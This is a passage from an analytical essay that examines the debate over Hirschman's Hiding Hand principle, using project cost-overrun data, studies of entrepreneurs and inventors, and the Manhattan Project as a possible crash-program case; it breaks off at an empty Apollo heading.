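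Flyvbjerg had already defended measuring first-year use in his 2016 paper. He says that when projects have figures for several years, a shortfall in the first year usually means a shortfall later. More than five years after the Channel Tunnel opened, it carried 45 percent of the train passengers and 40 percent of the rail freight that forecasters had expected in the opening year. He also argued that development effects, such as higher property values near a railway, should be roughly proportional to traffic, so forecasters who overestimated the traffic must have overestimated those effects too.

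In 2018 Flyvbjerg also cited a review of the evidence by the transport economist Roger Vickerman. Vickerman found that wider benefits, where they exist, typically add 10 to 20 percent to a transport project's direct benefits. They can be positive for some regions and negative for others, and some of what analysts measure may be direct benefits counted twice. Vickerman concluded that wider benefits would rescue a failing project only in "very particular cases". Flyvbjerg notes that the 10 to 20 percent leaves out environmental and social costs, which are often large. Streeten's example of the Aswan dam, where farmers had to buy fertilizer to replace the silt, shows that indirect effects can also lower a project's value.

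The arithmetic supports Flyvbjerg for transport. The 327 projects with both ratios averaged a benefit ratio of 0.89 and a cost ratio of 1.53. If the forecasters left out wider benefits worth 20 percent of the direct ones, counting them would raise the benefit ratio to 1.07. They would have to be worth 72 percent for the benefit ratio to match the cost ratio. If the forecasters had already included them, adding them to the actual benefits as well would hardly change the ratio.

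Flyvbjerg's answer works less well for skills. Property values near a railway depend on how many people ride the trains, but an engineer learns from building the railway whether or not anyone rides it. Hirschman thought managers learned most from the projects that gave them most trouble. If so, the benefits Flyvbjerg leaves out would be largest where his ratios look worst. A review of transport projects is also little help in judging what Peru gained when San Lorenzo trained administrators for later land schemes. Flyvbjerg says people who appeal to wider benefits rarely offer evidence of them, because "the evidence does not exist". That is a good reason not to approve a project because of such benefits, since a sponsor could otherwise claim any amount. But it doesn't show that the benefits were small in projects where nobody measured them. For factories, farms and a country's first large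 projects, Room's objection stands, though neither he nor Hirschman can put a figure on these benefits.

### Ika's 161 projects

Ika, who studies project management, is the only one of these critics who tested the principle on new data. He accuses Flyvbjerg of attacking a straw man. Hirschman wrote about difficulties and the ability to solve them, and Ika complains that Flyvbjerg ignored both and treated project management as a "black box". He finds it ironic that Flyvbjerg used cost-benefit analysis to refute a principle that Hirschman devised as an argument against it.

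Flyvbjerg replies that his figures include both the difficulties and the problem-solving. A difficulty raises a project's cost or reduces its benefits, for example by delaying the opening. Problem-solving lowers the cost, when managers find a cheaper method, or raises the benefits, when they find more users. This is correct, but the two effects can't be separated using only the totals. If a project costs 110 instead of 100, its managers may have met a difficulty that would have added 50 and avoided 40 of it, or met one that added 10 and avoided none of it. The cost ratio is 1.10 in both cases, but only the first is what Hirschman described.

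In his own study, Ika distinguished between the success of a project's management and the success of the project itself. Management succeeds if the work is efficient, on time and within budget. The project succeeds if the result is fit for use and has the intended effect. A school that opens two years late at twice its budget but teaches children well is a management failure and a project success. Ika assigned such cases to the Hiding Hand, because the project succeeded despite its troubles. He assigned projects that failed in both respects to the planning fallacy.

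The data came from a survey of World Bank project supervisors. According to Flyvbjerg, Ika asked them to recall a completed or nearly completed project they knew and rate aspects of its performance on a seven-point scale. Ika counted ratings of 1 to 3 as failure and 4 to 7 as success. *A Test of Hirschman’s Hiding Hand Principle in World Bank-Financed Hydropower Projects* (Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins, 2023) gives his results as 13 percent for the Hiding Hand and 3.1 percent for the planning fallacy. The rest of the table follows from those two percentages and the 161 projects.

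| Supervisors' ratings | Ika's label | Share | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management failed, project succeeded | Hiding Hand | 13% | 21 |
| Management failed, project failed | Planning fallacy | 3.1% | 5 |
| Management succeeded | Neither | about 84% | 135 |

The Hiding Hand was about four times as common as the planning fallacy (21 projects to 5). Ika concludes that it "prevails", though he adds that future research should check the finding. The sample is small, but the split is unlikely to be due to chance. If each of the 26 projects had been equally likely to fall into either group, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 400 samples.

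But Ika's result shows only that the Hiding Hand was more common than the planning fallacy. He found the Hiding Hand in 13 percent of his projects, a smaller share than the 22 percent Flyvbjerg and Sunstein found in theirs, so his figures are not evidence that it is typical.

Flyvbjerg objects that Ika's survey relied on what supervisors remembered and felt, whereas he compared estimates with accounts. He argues that people tend to remember outcomes as better than they were, and that those involved in a project have an interest in making it look successful and may come to believe their own version. His example is rebaselining, which means replacing the original budget with a later, higher one and measuring the final cost against that. The organizers of the 2012 London Olympics did this and turned a large overrun into an apparent small saving.

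Rebaselining could explain much of Ika's result. A supervisor who remembers the revised budget can honestly report that the project kept to it. Based on supervisors' ratings, Ika classed only 26 of the 161 projects, or 16 percent, as management failures. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins found from the World Bank's own documents that 23 of 43 hydroelectric dams, more than half, had cost at least 10 percent more than estimated. The gap is wide, though the comparison is rough because dams overrun more than most projects do.

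World Bank failure rates also provide a rough check on the supervisors' view of outcomes. *New evidence on why some development projects fail* (Devpolicy, 2014) reports that 17 percent of World Bank projects between 2009 and 2011 did not reach satisfactory outcomes. In Ika's sample, 3.1 percent failed after poor management. To reach 17 percent, another 14 percent would have to have failed after good management, so well-managed projects would have produced more than four times as many failures as badly managed ones. This is possible because his sample has more well-managed projects, but it is easier to believe that supervisors were generous or chose to recall projects they were proud of.

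Flyvbjerg also objects that Ika's scale has three points for failure and four for success, so even random answers would produce more successes than failures. That is true, but the effect is small. If supervisors had answered at random, about 24 percent of projects would have been in the Hiding Hand group and 18 percent in the planning fallacy group, a ratio of 4 to 3. Ika's ratio was more than 4 to 1. The scale would matter more if many supervisors had chosen 4, the middle rating, for projects they considered neither good nor bad, but Flyvbjerg doesn't show that they did. He says it is hard to believe that Ika was unaware of the bias, but he gives no evidence that Ika knew about it.

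Ika also wrote that the Hiding Hand fits well with optimism bias. Flyvbjerg answered that people with optimism bias overestimate benefits, whereas Hirschman's planners underestimate them. He is right that the two ideas differ on benefits, but in both, planners underestimate costs.

### Why the two studies give opposite answers

Flyvbjerg finds the planning fallacy in 80 percent of projects, and Ika finds it in 3 percent. Flyvbjerg argues that both results can't be true of projects in general, but they could be, because the two men define the term differently. Flyvbjerg's malevolent group includes every project that isn't benevolent. Ika uses "planning fallacy" only when both the management and the project failed, and gives no label to the 84 percent of projects whose management succeeded.

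Flyvbjerg also says that if Ika were right, he would have overturned decades of research on the planning fallacy. But that research compares forecasts with results. A railway can cost more and carry fewer people than forecast, as the research predicts, and its supervisor can still truthfully call it a success.

That is possible because Flyvbjerg's ratios measure errors in forecasts, not what a project was worth. With the average errors in his database, a project with a planned cost of 100 and a planned benefit of 300 would cost 139 and return 270. It would still gain 131, but he would count it as malevolent because its benefit ratio of 0.90 is lower than its cost ratio of 1.39. Ika would count it as a case of the Hiding Hand if its supervisor rated the overrun as a management failure and the result as a success. Neither label fits, because planners who knew the true figures would have built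 it anyway, so their ignorance did no good or harm.

Flyvbjerg's rule also goes wrong in a way that matters more to Hirschman. The earlier reconstruction of the case Hirschman praised had a planned cost of 100, a planned benefit of 120, a hidden difficulty of 50 and problem-solving worth 40, which left a gain of 10. If the managers solved their problem by cutting costs, the cost came to 110 and the benefit stayed at 120, so the project is malevolent under Flyvbjerg's rule. The table compares this project with three others.

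| Project | Planned cost and benefit | Actual cost and benefit | Cost ratio | Benefit ratio | Net gain | Flyvbjerg's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large planned gain, average errors | 100, 300 | 139, 270 | 1.39 | 0.90 | 131 | Malevolent |
| Difficulty of 50, solutions save 40 | 100, 120 | 110, 120 | 1.10 | 1.00 | 10 | Malevolent |
| Difficulty of 50, solutions add 50 in benefits | 100, 120 | 150, 170 | 1.50 | 1.42 | 20 | Malevolent |
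| No difficulty, cheaper and less used than planned | 100, 120 | 70, 96 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 26 | Benevolent |

In the third row the solutions make up for the difficulty in full, and the project earns exactly the gain its planners expected. It is still malevolent by Flyvbjerg's rule, because 50 is a larger share of the planned cost than of the planned benefit. The managers would have had to add more than 60 in benefits for the project to count as benevolent. In the last row the project counts as benevolent even though nothing went wrong and nobody had to be ingenious.

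Flyvbjerg counts a project as benevolent if its benefit ratio is higher than its cost ratio, which means its benefits were larger relative to its costs than the planners expected. Any such project that was expected to show a gain was therefore worth building. The projects he counts as malevolent are a mixture of good and bad, and nobody can say how many were good, because the database contains the errors in the estimates but not the sums of money.

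Flyvbjerg has some justification for his strict rule, which he took from Hirschman's remark that the search for solutions often made a project "particularly valuable". A project that only recovers from its troubles is not particularly valuable. But Hirschman also described the two underestimates as offsetting each other, and the third row fits that description. In his 2018 answer, Flyvbjerg still writes as if a project became viable when its benefit overrun exceeded its cost overrun. A project that looked worthwhile at the start is viable if it meets that condition, but many projects are viable without meeting it. He does not answer the net-value objection.

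Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins did measure net value for their 43 dams, which the World Bank had financed and which were completed between 1977 and 2015. They adapted Ika's method, counting a dam as a success if its discounted benefits over forty years exceeded its discounted costs. Of the 23 dams with significant cost overruns, 14 succeeded and 9 failed. They call the 14 benevolent (33 percent of the sample) and the 9 malevolent (21 percent), and conclude that the Benevolent Hiding Hand dominates. Their sample is too small to show that, because a split at least as uneven as 14 to 9 would occur by chance about 40 percent of the time if the two kinds were equally common. It does show that dams with large overruns are often still worth building. About three quarters of all 43 dams were worth building.

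Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins also applied Flyvbjerg's comparison of averages, and their dams passed it, with a benefit ratio of 1.89 and a cost ratio of 1.52. The dams in Flyvbjerg's database averaged 0.89 for benefits and 1.96 for costs. Much of the difference in benefits probably comes from how each study measured them. Flyvbjerg used the electricity a dam generates, while Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins used the cost of building and running the fossil-fuel plants that the dam replaces. If fuel becomes more expensive than the planners expected, a dam that generates exactly the forecast amount will have a benefit ratio above 1. The country is better off, but a rise in the price of oil is the kind of outside rescue that Sawyer described. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins attribute the gains to the managers' ingenuity, but their figures can't show that this was the cause.

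They have the same trouble as Ika in identifying the Hiding Hand. A project that overran and was still worthwhile fits Hirschman's principle only if its planners would have rejected it had they foreseen the overrun. Some of the 14 dams may have looked so good on paper that no plausible overrun would have deterred their planners.

### Projects that nobody built

All the figures so far come from projects that went ahead. Planners can build something that isn't worth its cost or refuse something that is, and Hirschman was worried about the second mistake. When a well-informed board turns down a good canal, there is no final cost or traffic to record, so Flyvbjerg's database doesn't include the mistake.

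In his 2016 paper, Flyvbjerg concludes that ignorance is bad if "bad" means that it leads people to start projects they should not have started. By that definition ignorance can only do harm, because any good project it gets started doesn't count in its favor. In 2018 he says that he tested Hirschman's statement that planners underestimate costs and decide to invest "in consequence". He tested whether planners underestimate costs, but not whether they invest as a result. To test that, he would need to know what they would have done with the right figures, which a cost ratio doesn't show.

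Suppose a hundred proposals each have a planned gain of 20 and a hidden difficulty of 50. In 78 of them, problem-solving is worth 20 and the project loses 10. In the other 22, it is worth enough for the project to gain. Planners who don't know about the difficulty build all hundred and lose 780 on the failures. Planners who know about it but have little confidence in their own ability build none and gain nothing. Ignorance is better if the 22 successes gain more than 780 in total, or a little over 35 each. So the Hiding Hand could be beneficial or ruinous on balance with the same 78 percent failure rate.

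The example favors Hirschman in one respect, because it compares ignorant planners only with timid ones. Planners who saw the difficulties and judged their ability correctly would build the 22 good projects and refuse the rest, doing better than either group. Refusing a good project also loses less than the project's full gain if the money goes to something else. If the board builds a road that gains 15 instead of a canal that would have gained 20, it loses only 5.

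There is some indirect evidence that better-informed planners refuse good projects. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins cite a study they did with a colleague of appraisers who raise a dam's estimated cost in line with past overruns but make no allowance for how its benefits may turn out. They say these appraisers abandon many projects that would have brought large gains. Like Sawyer's cases, this supports better forecasts of benefits, but it doesn't follow that planners should know less about costs.

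We also can't learn from completed dams what would have happened with the ones nobody built. A researcher would have to follow proposals that boards rejected because of a known difficulty, and look for cases in which somebody else later went ahead, perhaps in another country or under another government. Hirschman didn't do this either, and he could not point to a project that planners had refused and regretted. Without this evidence, neither Flyvbjerg nor Hirschman's defenders can show whether ignorance does harm or good on balance.

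### One project in five

Flyvbjerg agrees with all three critics that the Hiding Hand exists. He accepts Ika's view that the World Bank's push for cost-benefit analysis, though of some use, was a misguided attempt to quantify everything. He also grants Lepenies that people may stumble upon success more often than they plan it. But he insists that his question was whether the Hiding Hand is typical, as Hirschman claimed, not whether it exists. He concludes that it isn't typical, because it appears in only one fifth of projects.

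This is less of a retreat than it may seem. Ika says Flyvbjerg believes there is no such thing as beneficial ignorance, but Flyvbjerg's 2016 paper already allowed for special cases and named two. His tone did change. In 2016 he called his findings a "devastating verdict", and two years later he recommended Hirschman's original thoughts as a good starting point for finding out when the Hiding Hand works.

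Flyvbjerg's insistence on the word "typical" answers part of the criticism. If a sponsor says a project will probably be all right because people usually find a way, his figures are a good answer, at least for infrastructure. Ika's 13 percent and the 33 percent for dams don't contradict him, since both are minorities. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins themselves say the Hiding Hand is not typical.

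But Hirschman's "typically" described how projects begin, whereas Flyvbjerg's one fifth is a share of projects that ended a certain way. Flyvbjerg's cost figures fit Hirschman's claim about beginnings, since the average project of every type cost more than its planners expected. They don't establish it, because a planner who underestimated a cost might have been willing to pay the full price anyway. The figures do count against the hope that projects are rescued from unexpected trouble as regularly as they run into it.

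Ika argues that finding out where the Hiding Hand works is more important than arguing about whether the principle is right. Flyvbjerg agrees that the circumstances are worth understanding. In *Abolish, Accept, Apply*, Thiel and Grabher (2023) discuss some later writers who hold that Flyvbjerg's account and Hirschman's each have a place.

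## When underestimating difficulty can help: work since 2018

Flyvbjerg's 2018 reply left open when the Hiding Hand works. Since then, researchers have mostly tried to combine his account and Hirschman's in a single theory. The most useful evidence on when optimism helps comes from older studies of people who enter markets or try to sell inventions.

### Attempts to join the two accounts

Thiel and Grabher describe two such attempts. Kreiner argued in 2020 that Hirschman and Flyvbjerg have different ideas of what a project is. In Flyvbjerg's view, people carry out a finished design, so any departure from the estimate is an error. In Hirschman's, they discover what they are making as they go, and surprises are part of the work. Kreiner considered both ideas legitimate and thought no common standard could be used to compare them. The difference may explain why the two sides misunderstand each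 other, but it doesn't help a board decide whether to dig a canal.

In *Moving Beyond the Planning Fallacy*, Ika, Pinto and Love (2022) proposed a principle of project behavior, the Fifth Hand, that allows for both accounts. They hold that planners' bias doesn't determine whether a project succeeds or fails. According to Thiel and Grabher, the principle should help people judge when to trust their instincts, when to use statistics and when to apply a rule of thumb. It would answer Flyvbjerg's question if it came with a way to tell these situations apart. But a principle that allows for both outcomes can be proved wrong only if it predicts which projects will succeed and which will fail. Ika and his co-authors leave how to detect the Fifth Hand to a research agenda.

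*Exploring and Advancing the Fifth Hand Principle of Project Behavior* (2025), a case study of a project at the Danish Tax Authority, was a first attempt to apply the principle. It describes a project that behaved in contradictory ways and was a success or a failure depending on whether one looked at it as a whole or up close. San Lorenzo was ambiguous in the same way. But the case study doesn't show whether anyone's ignorance made the Danish project better or worse.

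Thiel and Grabher instead distinguish three ways people deal with what they don't know. People can try to abolish ignorance by studying the project longer and comparing it with earlier ones, as Flyvbjerg recommends. They can expect some surprises and prepare for them by keeping staff alert to small problems or by trying several solutions in parallel. Or they can apply ignorance, setting aside what they know so that it doesn't limit them.

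Thiel and Grabher looked for these attitudes in Germany, where two large projects had become national embarrassments. Berlin's new airport cancelled its 2012 opening ceremony four weeks before the date, and Hamburg's Elbphilharmonie concert hall ran far over budget. The official inquiries aimed to eliminate ignorance. A federal commission blamed poor information at the planning stage and the habit of starting construction before the detailed plans were ready. Thiel and Grabher then returned to interviews with 85 people who had worked on six large German projects, and found that most of them accepted ignorance as part of the job. One project manager said that planning everything first would have taken three more years. Others had done such research early and then lacked time at the end.

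Some architects and engineers deliberately set aside what they knew. One architect said that experience eventually becomes a limitation and that a new project needs a certain naivety. But the interviews also revealed a less attractive kind of ignorance, in which euphoria about a prestigious project made questions about risk sound like defeatism. Thiel and Grabher group forgetting old routines with hiding bad news because somebody produces the ignorance in both cases, but the effects are very different. An architect who forgets how concert halls usually look may still give his client an honest estimate, whereas a sponsor who silences questions about risk deprives the client of one.

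Thiel and Grabher's interviews show that planning has drawbacks, which people on the job weigh against what they expect to learn. The study didn't measure whether projects turned out better when their managers accepted ignorance. *Planning to Fail*, an analysis of 2,002 projects, found such drawbacks in low-risk projects, where detailed planning of areas such as risk and procurement added little value and made the work slower and more expensive. This is a reason to plan less when little can go wrong, which is nearly the opposite of Hirschman's case, where a great deal goes wrong and the planner is better off not knowing.

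### The case for finding out first

Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner devoted a chapter of *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) to the question "Can Ignorance Be Your Friend?" They begin with the recording studio that Jimi Hendrix commissioned in New York in the late 1960s. The work went over budget and the money ran out, but the studio became one of the most famous in the world. Flyvbjerg and Gardner don't dispute such stories, but they object that people retell only the ones that ended well. They take the odds from Flyvbjerg's earlier finding that the Hiding Hand is benevolent in about one project in five.

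The Sydney Opera House is the hardest case for them. Ove Arup, whose firm engineered it, thought that it would probably not exist if people had known the real cost, and he called the misleading first estimate one of the circumstances that "made this miracle possible". Flyvbjerg counters that the architect, Jørn Utzon, left in the middle of the quarrel over money and built comparatively little afterwards, so the world may have lost other buildings of the same quality. Nobody can check either claim, but both belong in a full account.

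The book's more important argument is that planners can get the creativity Hirschman described without being surprised by difficulties partway through a project. The architect Frank Gehry works through many models before construction begins, and the film studio Pixar makes many rough versions of a film before animating the final one. Both find and solve problems while mistakes are still cheap to fix. If this works in general, discovering problems late, as Hirschman described, only adds expense.

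Hirschman could have answered that a planner with a cardboard model can still walk away, whereas he thought people try harder once they have too much at stake to give up. Gehry and Pixar also had long records of success, so they didn't need anyone to hide the difficulties. Their methods show how confident people should plan, but Hirschman was worried about people who would stop once the first model showed them how hard the job was.

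Others doubt that planners can find out enough. Flyvbjerg's main remedy for optimism is reference class forecasting, in which the planner looks at how far a group of similar finished projects overran and raises the estimate accordingly. Love, Ika and Pinto, in *Homo Heuristicus*, accept that this helps with risks whose frequency is known, but argue that it fails under uncertainty, when nobody can assign a probability to events such as a pandemic. They recommend rules of thumb that ignore part of the available information. They compare reference class forecasting to setting a teenager's watch an hour ahead because he always comes home late. This corrects the time but not the cause of his lateness, and he soon learns to allow for the extra hour.

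The comparison is fair up to a point, but Love and his co-authors say that researchers have yet to work out which rules of thumb would suit cost estimates. Using a rule that leaves out information also differs from not knowing about a difficulty, since an estimator who adds a round sum for surprises expects some to occur.

### People who bet on themselves

Hirschman's principle depends on people being too timid. In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), the economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo tested how people behave when they can choose whether to compete. In each round, players decided privately whether to enter a market with room for a limited number of firms. The entrants who ranked high enough to fit shared $50, with more for the higher ranks, and every other entrant lost $10. If there was room for four, nine entrants would break even as a group, because the other five would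 lose a total of $50. Ranks were random in some rounds and depended on a test of skill in others.

More people entered when the ranks depended on skill. The excess was largest in groups whose members had volunteered after hearing that skill would matter, and the entrants in those groups usually lost money overall. They had forecast the number of rivals fairly well, so they knew about the difficulty, but they overrated themselves, apparently because each forgot that the other volunteers had also come because they thought they were good. Nobody else in the experiment gained from their losses. In a real market, customers might gain if the extra competitors lowered prices before going bankrupt.

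Inventors did somewhat better as a group. In *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), Thomas Åstebro studied 1,091 inventions whose inventors had asked a Canadian service to assess them. Only 75 reached the market, and 60 percent of those lost money, so no more than about 30, or 3 percent of all the inventions, were profitable. Six earned returns above 1,400 percent. Investing in all 1,091 would have returned 11.4 percent a year, more than a safe investment paid but less than funds that invest in young companies earned.

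The typical inventor therefore lost, while inventors as a group gained a little. Society probably did better than the inventors, because the inventors' returns don't include what customers gained from the successful products. This result is the closest any of these studies comes to a benevolent outcome, and it depends on a handful of winners. It also isn't clear that ignorance was necessary, since some inventors may have known the odds and liked a long shot, as lottery players do.

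Daniel Kahneman reports in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that of 411 inventions to which an invention-assessment service gave its lowest grade, five reached the market and none succeeded. Nearly half of the inventors who received a discouraging assessment carried on anyway, and on average they doubled their losses before giving up. The assessors could recognize hopeless inventions, and inventors who ignored their assessments didn't discover a hidden talent for solving problems.

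Optimism also hurt projects at the World Bank. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins cite a study by Ika and Feeny of about 2,800 Bank projects, some 60 percent of which suffered from optimism bias, which lowered the likelihood of satisfactory performance by 17 to 20 percent. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins nevertheless take this as a sign of the Benevolent Hiding Hand, because many optimistic projects turned out well. But if projects with realistic forecasts turned out well more often, the successes among the optimistic ones are not evidence that optimism helped. Neither the Bank's records nor Flyvbjerg's database can show whether some good projects would never have started without optimism.

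### Six conditions

Nobody has tested a complete list of the circumstances in which ignorance helps. The one that follows is a synthesis of these studies, Hirschman's own caveats and the earlier reconstruction of his argument. For ignorance of a difficulty to improve the outcome of a single project, three things have to be true:

1. The planner is too timid, meaning that he underrates his ability to solve problems. A planner who rates it correctly will accept the good projects even when he sees the difficulties, so hiding them can only add bad ones.
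2. The people on the project can solve the difficulty well enough to make the project worth its full cost. If they can't, ignorance has caused a loss.
3. The difficulty appears after the planner has committed himself, but while he can still change something. If it appears sooner, he gives up. If it appears when the bridge is already open and empty, there is little left to solve.

A government or a bank that lets many planners go ahead in ignorance needs three more things to be true:

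4. The possible loss has a limit, because a single very large loss can cancel the gains from many rescued projects.
5. The lessons carry over to later projects. A project that loses money can then still be worthwhile, and the planner stops needing to be ignorant.
6. The people who decide bear the cost. They then have a reason to judge their abilities honestly, and they don't impose a risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

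The experiments and the inventors count against the first condition, but both involve people who had volunteered. An official who will be blamed for a failed dam and get no credit for a good one has good reason to be timid. Love and his co-authors cite research suggesting that cost estimators are as prone to pessimism as to optimism, and say that about half of projects overrun. Flyvbjerg found that nine in ten transport projects did, and part of the gap may come from which estimate each side starts from. Cantarelli, in *Kahneman's legacy in project management* (2025), also notes that pessimism can lead planners to pad their budgets. Padding makes a good project look worse than it is, so timid planners do exist, although nobody knows how many good projects they turn down.

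The timid official is also a problem for the last condition, because making him bear the losses from failure would make him more careful when he is already too careful. He would have to share in the gains to judge a project correctly. The inventors in Åstebro's study risked their own money and kept the profits, so they met this condition almost perfectly, yet many still went on too long. Making people bear their own losses limits the harm to others but does not remove their optimism.

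Whether a difficulty can be solved depends partly on how many alternatives the project leaves open. The managers at Karnaphuli could try other plant species when the bamboo died, and a power company short of customers can look for them in the next town, but a railway with too few passengers has fewer remedies.

Thiel and Grabher argue that the debate has treated each project in isolation, although people take what they learned to the next one. They carry this knowledge mainly in their heads, including which construction firms are reliable in a crisis. When Thiel and Grabher studied the 2012 London Olympics, they found that the written lessons mostly helped people who had been there. A road agency that keeps its engineers can therefore expect to recover some of the losses from a mistake on later projects, but a city that builds one concert hall in a century and then disbands the team can't.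 Hamburg initially assigned half a post in its culture department to working out what the users of its concert hall needed.

Anyone who could verify all six conditions in advance would usually have a better remedy than ignorance. If a bank knows that an engineer underrates himself, it can show him how others got around the same kind of rock, or promise to share any loss. The conditions are more useful for deciding when to stop investigating. Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins recommend something like this, giving some weight to going ahead with promising dams before anyone has measured every risk, particularly in countries short of electricity. But they add that the World Bank appraises projects more professionally than most lenders, and that the Benevolent Hiding Hand may have done well in their sample because the cost-benefit analysis was good. If so, ignorance is safest when a serious search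 has left only a few difficulties undiscovered.

### A few very large overruns

Average overruns make the fourth condition look easier to meet than it is. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2011 that 1,471 information technology projects had cost 27 percent more than planned on average, but that one in six had cost 200 percent more on average. If every project counts equally, the other five-sixths must have averaged about 8 percent under budget. A manager who has run five such projects has a 40 percent chance of having had none of the large overruns, and he may well then believe that he is good at estimating.

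In the earlier reconstruction, a project with a planned cost of 100 and a benefit of 120 ran into trouble, but ingenuity left it with a gain of 10. If a similar project costs 200 percent more than planned, it costs 300 and loses 180, which wipes out the gains from eighteen such rescues. The technology sample had only five other projects for each bad one, so even if all five had been rescues, the six together would have lost 130. If the sponsor of the bad project had been able to stop after spending 50, the six would have broken even.

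Forecasting from past projects doesn't remove the problem. Love and his co-authors describe the Edinburgh tram, whose sponsors estimated the cost at 320 million pounds. A reference class forecast, based on similar rail projects, put the chance of staying below 400 million at 80 percent. The tram opened in 2014, three years late, at a reported cost of 776 million, and later forecasts put the total above a billion, including 228 million in interest on a thirty-year loan. Love and his co-authors take this as evidence against the method, but one tram can't show that, since one project in five should exceed such a figure. However, the figure doesn't measure how far costs could rise above it, which a sponsor needs to know to limit his loss.

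Large overruns don't always cause large losses. Unexpected geology made the Chukha dam in Bhutan cost 159 percent more than estimated, after adjusting for inflation, but according to Olasehinde-Williams and Jenkins it was still worth more than it cost. In their sample of 43 dams, the 14 that overran and succeeded gained 11.3 billion dollars in 2016 prices, about 800 million each on average, and the nine that overran and failed lost 2.3 billion, about 260 million each. This is the best monetary evidence that going ahead can pay even when some projects fail. The result depends on dams producing valuable power for decades, and the sample is too small to rule out rare disasters. If one dam in a hundred were ruinous, a sample of 43 would include none about 65 percent of the time.

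Sponsors also find it hard to stop once a project is under way, even if they reason correctly. Suppose the planner has spent his 100 and finds that he needs another 50 to finish. He should pay, because the finished project will be worth 120 and money already spent is no reason to stop. If he then finds that he needs 50 more, he should pay again for the same reason. If this happens four times in all, the project has cost 300 for a benefit of 120, although each decision was right given what he knew at the time. The National Children's Hospital in Dublin had an original budget of 400 million euros and an approved budget of 1.43 billion, and Love and his co-authors put its final cost at 2.4 billion.

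Few sponsors decide calmly whether to continue a project. Cantarelli explains that when stopping means a certain loss and continuing offers a chance to recover, people tend to continue, even at the risk of a larger loss. She cites an experiment by Juliusson in which optimistic participants were more likely to keep investing, while pessimistic ones tended to withdraw. So the optimism that gets a project started also makes it harder to end. She lists remedies that have helped, such as outside audits and showing decision makers what else the money could buy.

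A spending limit helps little if it applies late. In the example, a sponsor who refused to go beyond 150 would lose 150 instead of 180, because an unfinished project is worth nothing. The loss stays small only if the work comes in small stages, preferably ones that are useful by themselves. Flyvbjerg and Gardner recommend building this way and cite solar farms, which consist of many identical panels and rarely overrun by much. Hirschman's pilot farms had the same advantage. But a sponsor who can stop cheaply after the first stage can also give up at the first serious difficulty, and Hirschman relied on people being unable to give up. Dams and tunnels provide the commitment he wanted, but their losses are the hardest to limit.

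## Did earlier crash programs start by underestimating difficulty?

A crash program is a large, centrally funded effort to reach a technical goal by a near deadline. Crash programs are a natural place to look for the Hiding Hand because their sponsors usually attempt something nobody has done before, so they have many difficulties to overlook and will need a lot of ingenuity later. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and Apollo, which landed people on the Moon, are the usual models for a large effort in artificial intelligence (AI). Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project and the American Strategic Computing program were attempts at AI.

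The sponsors may have overlooked difficulties that would have deterred them, and ingenuity may then have made the result worth the cost, as Hirschman hoped. They may have overlooked them and been disappointed, as Flyvbjerg and Sunstein would expect. Or they may have known the work would be very hard and wanted the result enough to go ahead anyway.

### The atomic bomb

In October 1941 Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of American wartime research, told President Franklin Roosevelt that British scientists thought an atomic bomb was possible. Roosevelt asked him to find out whether the country could build one and at what cost, but not to start production without permission. In November a committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, and that separating enough of it would cost 50 to 100 million dollars, according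 to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, a copy of the Department of Energy's official history. The fiftyfold range for uranium made the estimate clearly a rough one.

Roosevelt committed himself in steps. In December 1941 Bush expected the physics, engineering plans and pilot plants to cost four or five million dollars, according to Atomic Archive's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official 1945 account. Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who took over the project in September 1942, recalled in his memoir that people then expected it to cost less than 100 million dollars in total (reprinted in Isegoria's *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal week*, 2025).

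Three months later, Bush told Roosevelt that the full program would cost $400 million. He said the scientists now thought each bomb would need more material, and that they would have to pursue several production methods at once because they could not yet tell which would work best. Nobody could be certain that a bomb would explode until one had been built. He expected enough material for six bombs in the first half of 1945. Roosevelt approved $500 million, a decision that Atomic Archive calls inevitable given his earlier commitments.

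The project had cost about 2 billion dollars by the end of the war, according to Veterans Breakfast Club's *The Manhattan Project*. That is about 5 times Bush's estimate of December 1942 and more than 20 times the figure Groves recalled. Both ratios are far above the average for any type of project in Flyvbjerg's database.

In 1944, physicists at the project's Los Alamos laboratory found that plutonium made in reactors gave off too many stray neutrons for the simplest bomb design, in which a gun fires one piece of metal into another. The pieces would have started to react too early and blown apart with little force. By then the government had nearly finished the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that would make the plutonium. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, reorganized it around implosion, a much harder design in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all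 sides. The design worked in the first test, in July 1945.

In these four programs, this episode comes closest to the case Hirschman praised. The problem appeared after the sponsors had invested too much to give up, and the project's staff solved it. If Groves had known about the neutrons in 1942, he might have dropped plutonium and relied on uranium, which would have left him with one bomb by August 1945 instead of two.

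Caution helped rescue the first large Hanford reactor, which shut itself down soon after it started because the reaction was producing xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons. The operators fixed this by loading more uranium, which they could do only because engineers at the chemical company DuPont had built in about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. The engineers had added the channels because they expected something to go wrong, though they hadn't foreseen the xenon.

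An accurate cost estimate would probably not have stopped the project. The expected cost had already risen at least fourfold between September and December 1942, and Roosevelt responded by approving more than Bush had estimated. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts the project's cost up to August 1945 at 20 billion dollars in 1996 prices, about 0.6 percent of the 3.3 trillion the United States spent on the whole war. An accurate completion date might have mattered more, because Roosevelt feared a German bomb and Germany surrendered two months before the test. But to know that the bomb would come too late, he would also have had to know when the war in Europe would end, which was not a difficulty of the project itself.

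Congress had little chance to refuse, because officials concealed the whole project from it, whereas Willie Brown concealed only the price. Bush advised Roosevelt to ask for money he could spend at his own discretion, because defending the project before an appropriations committee would ruin its secrecy.

### Apollo

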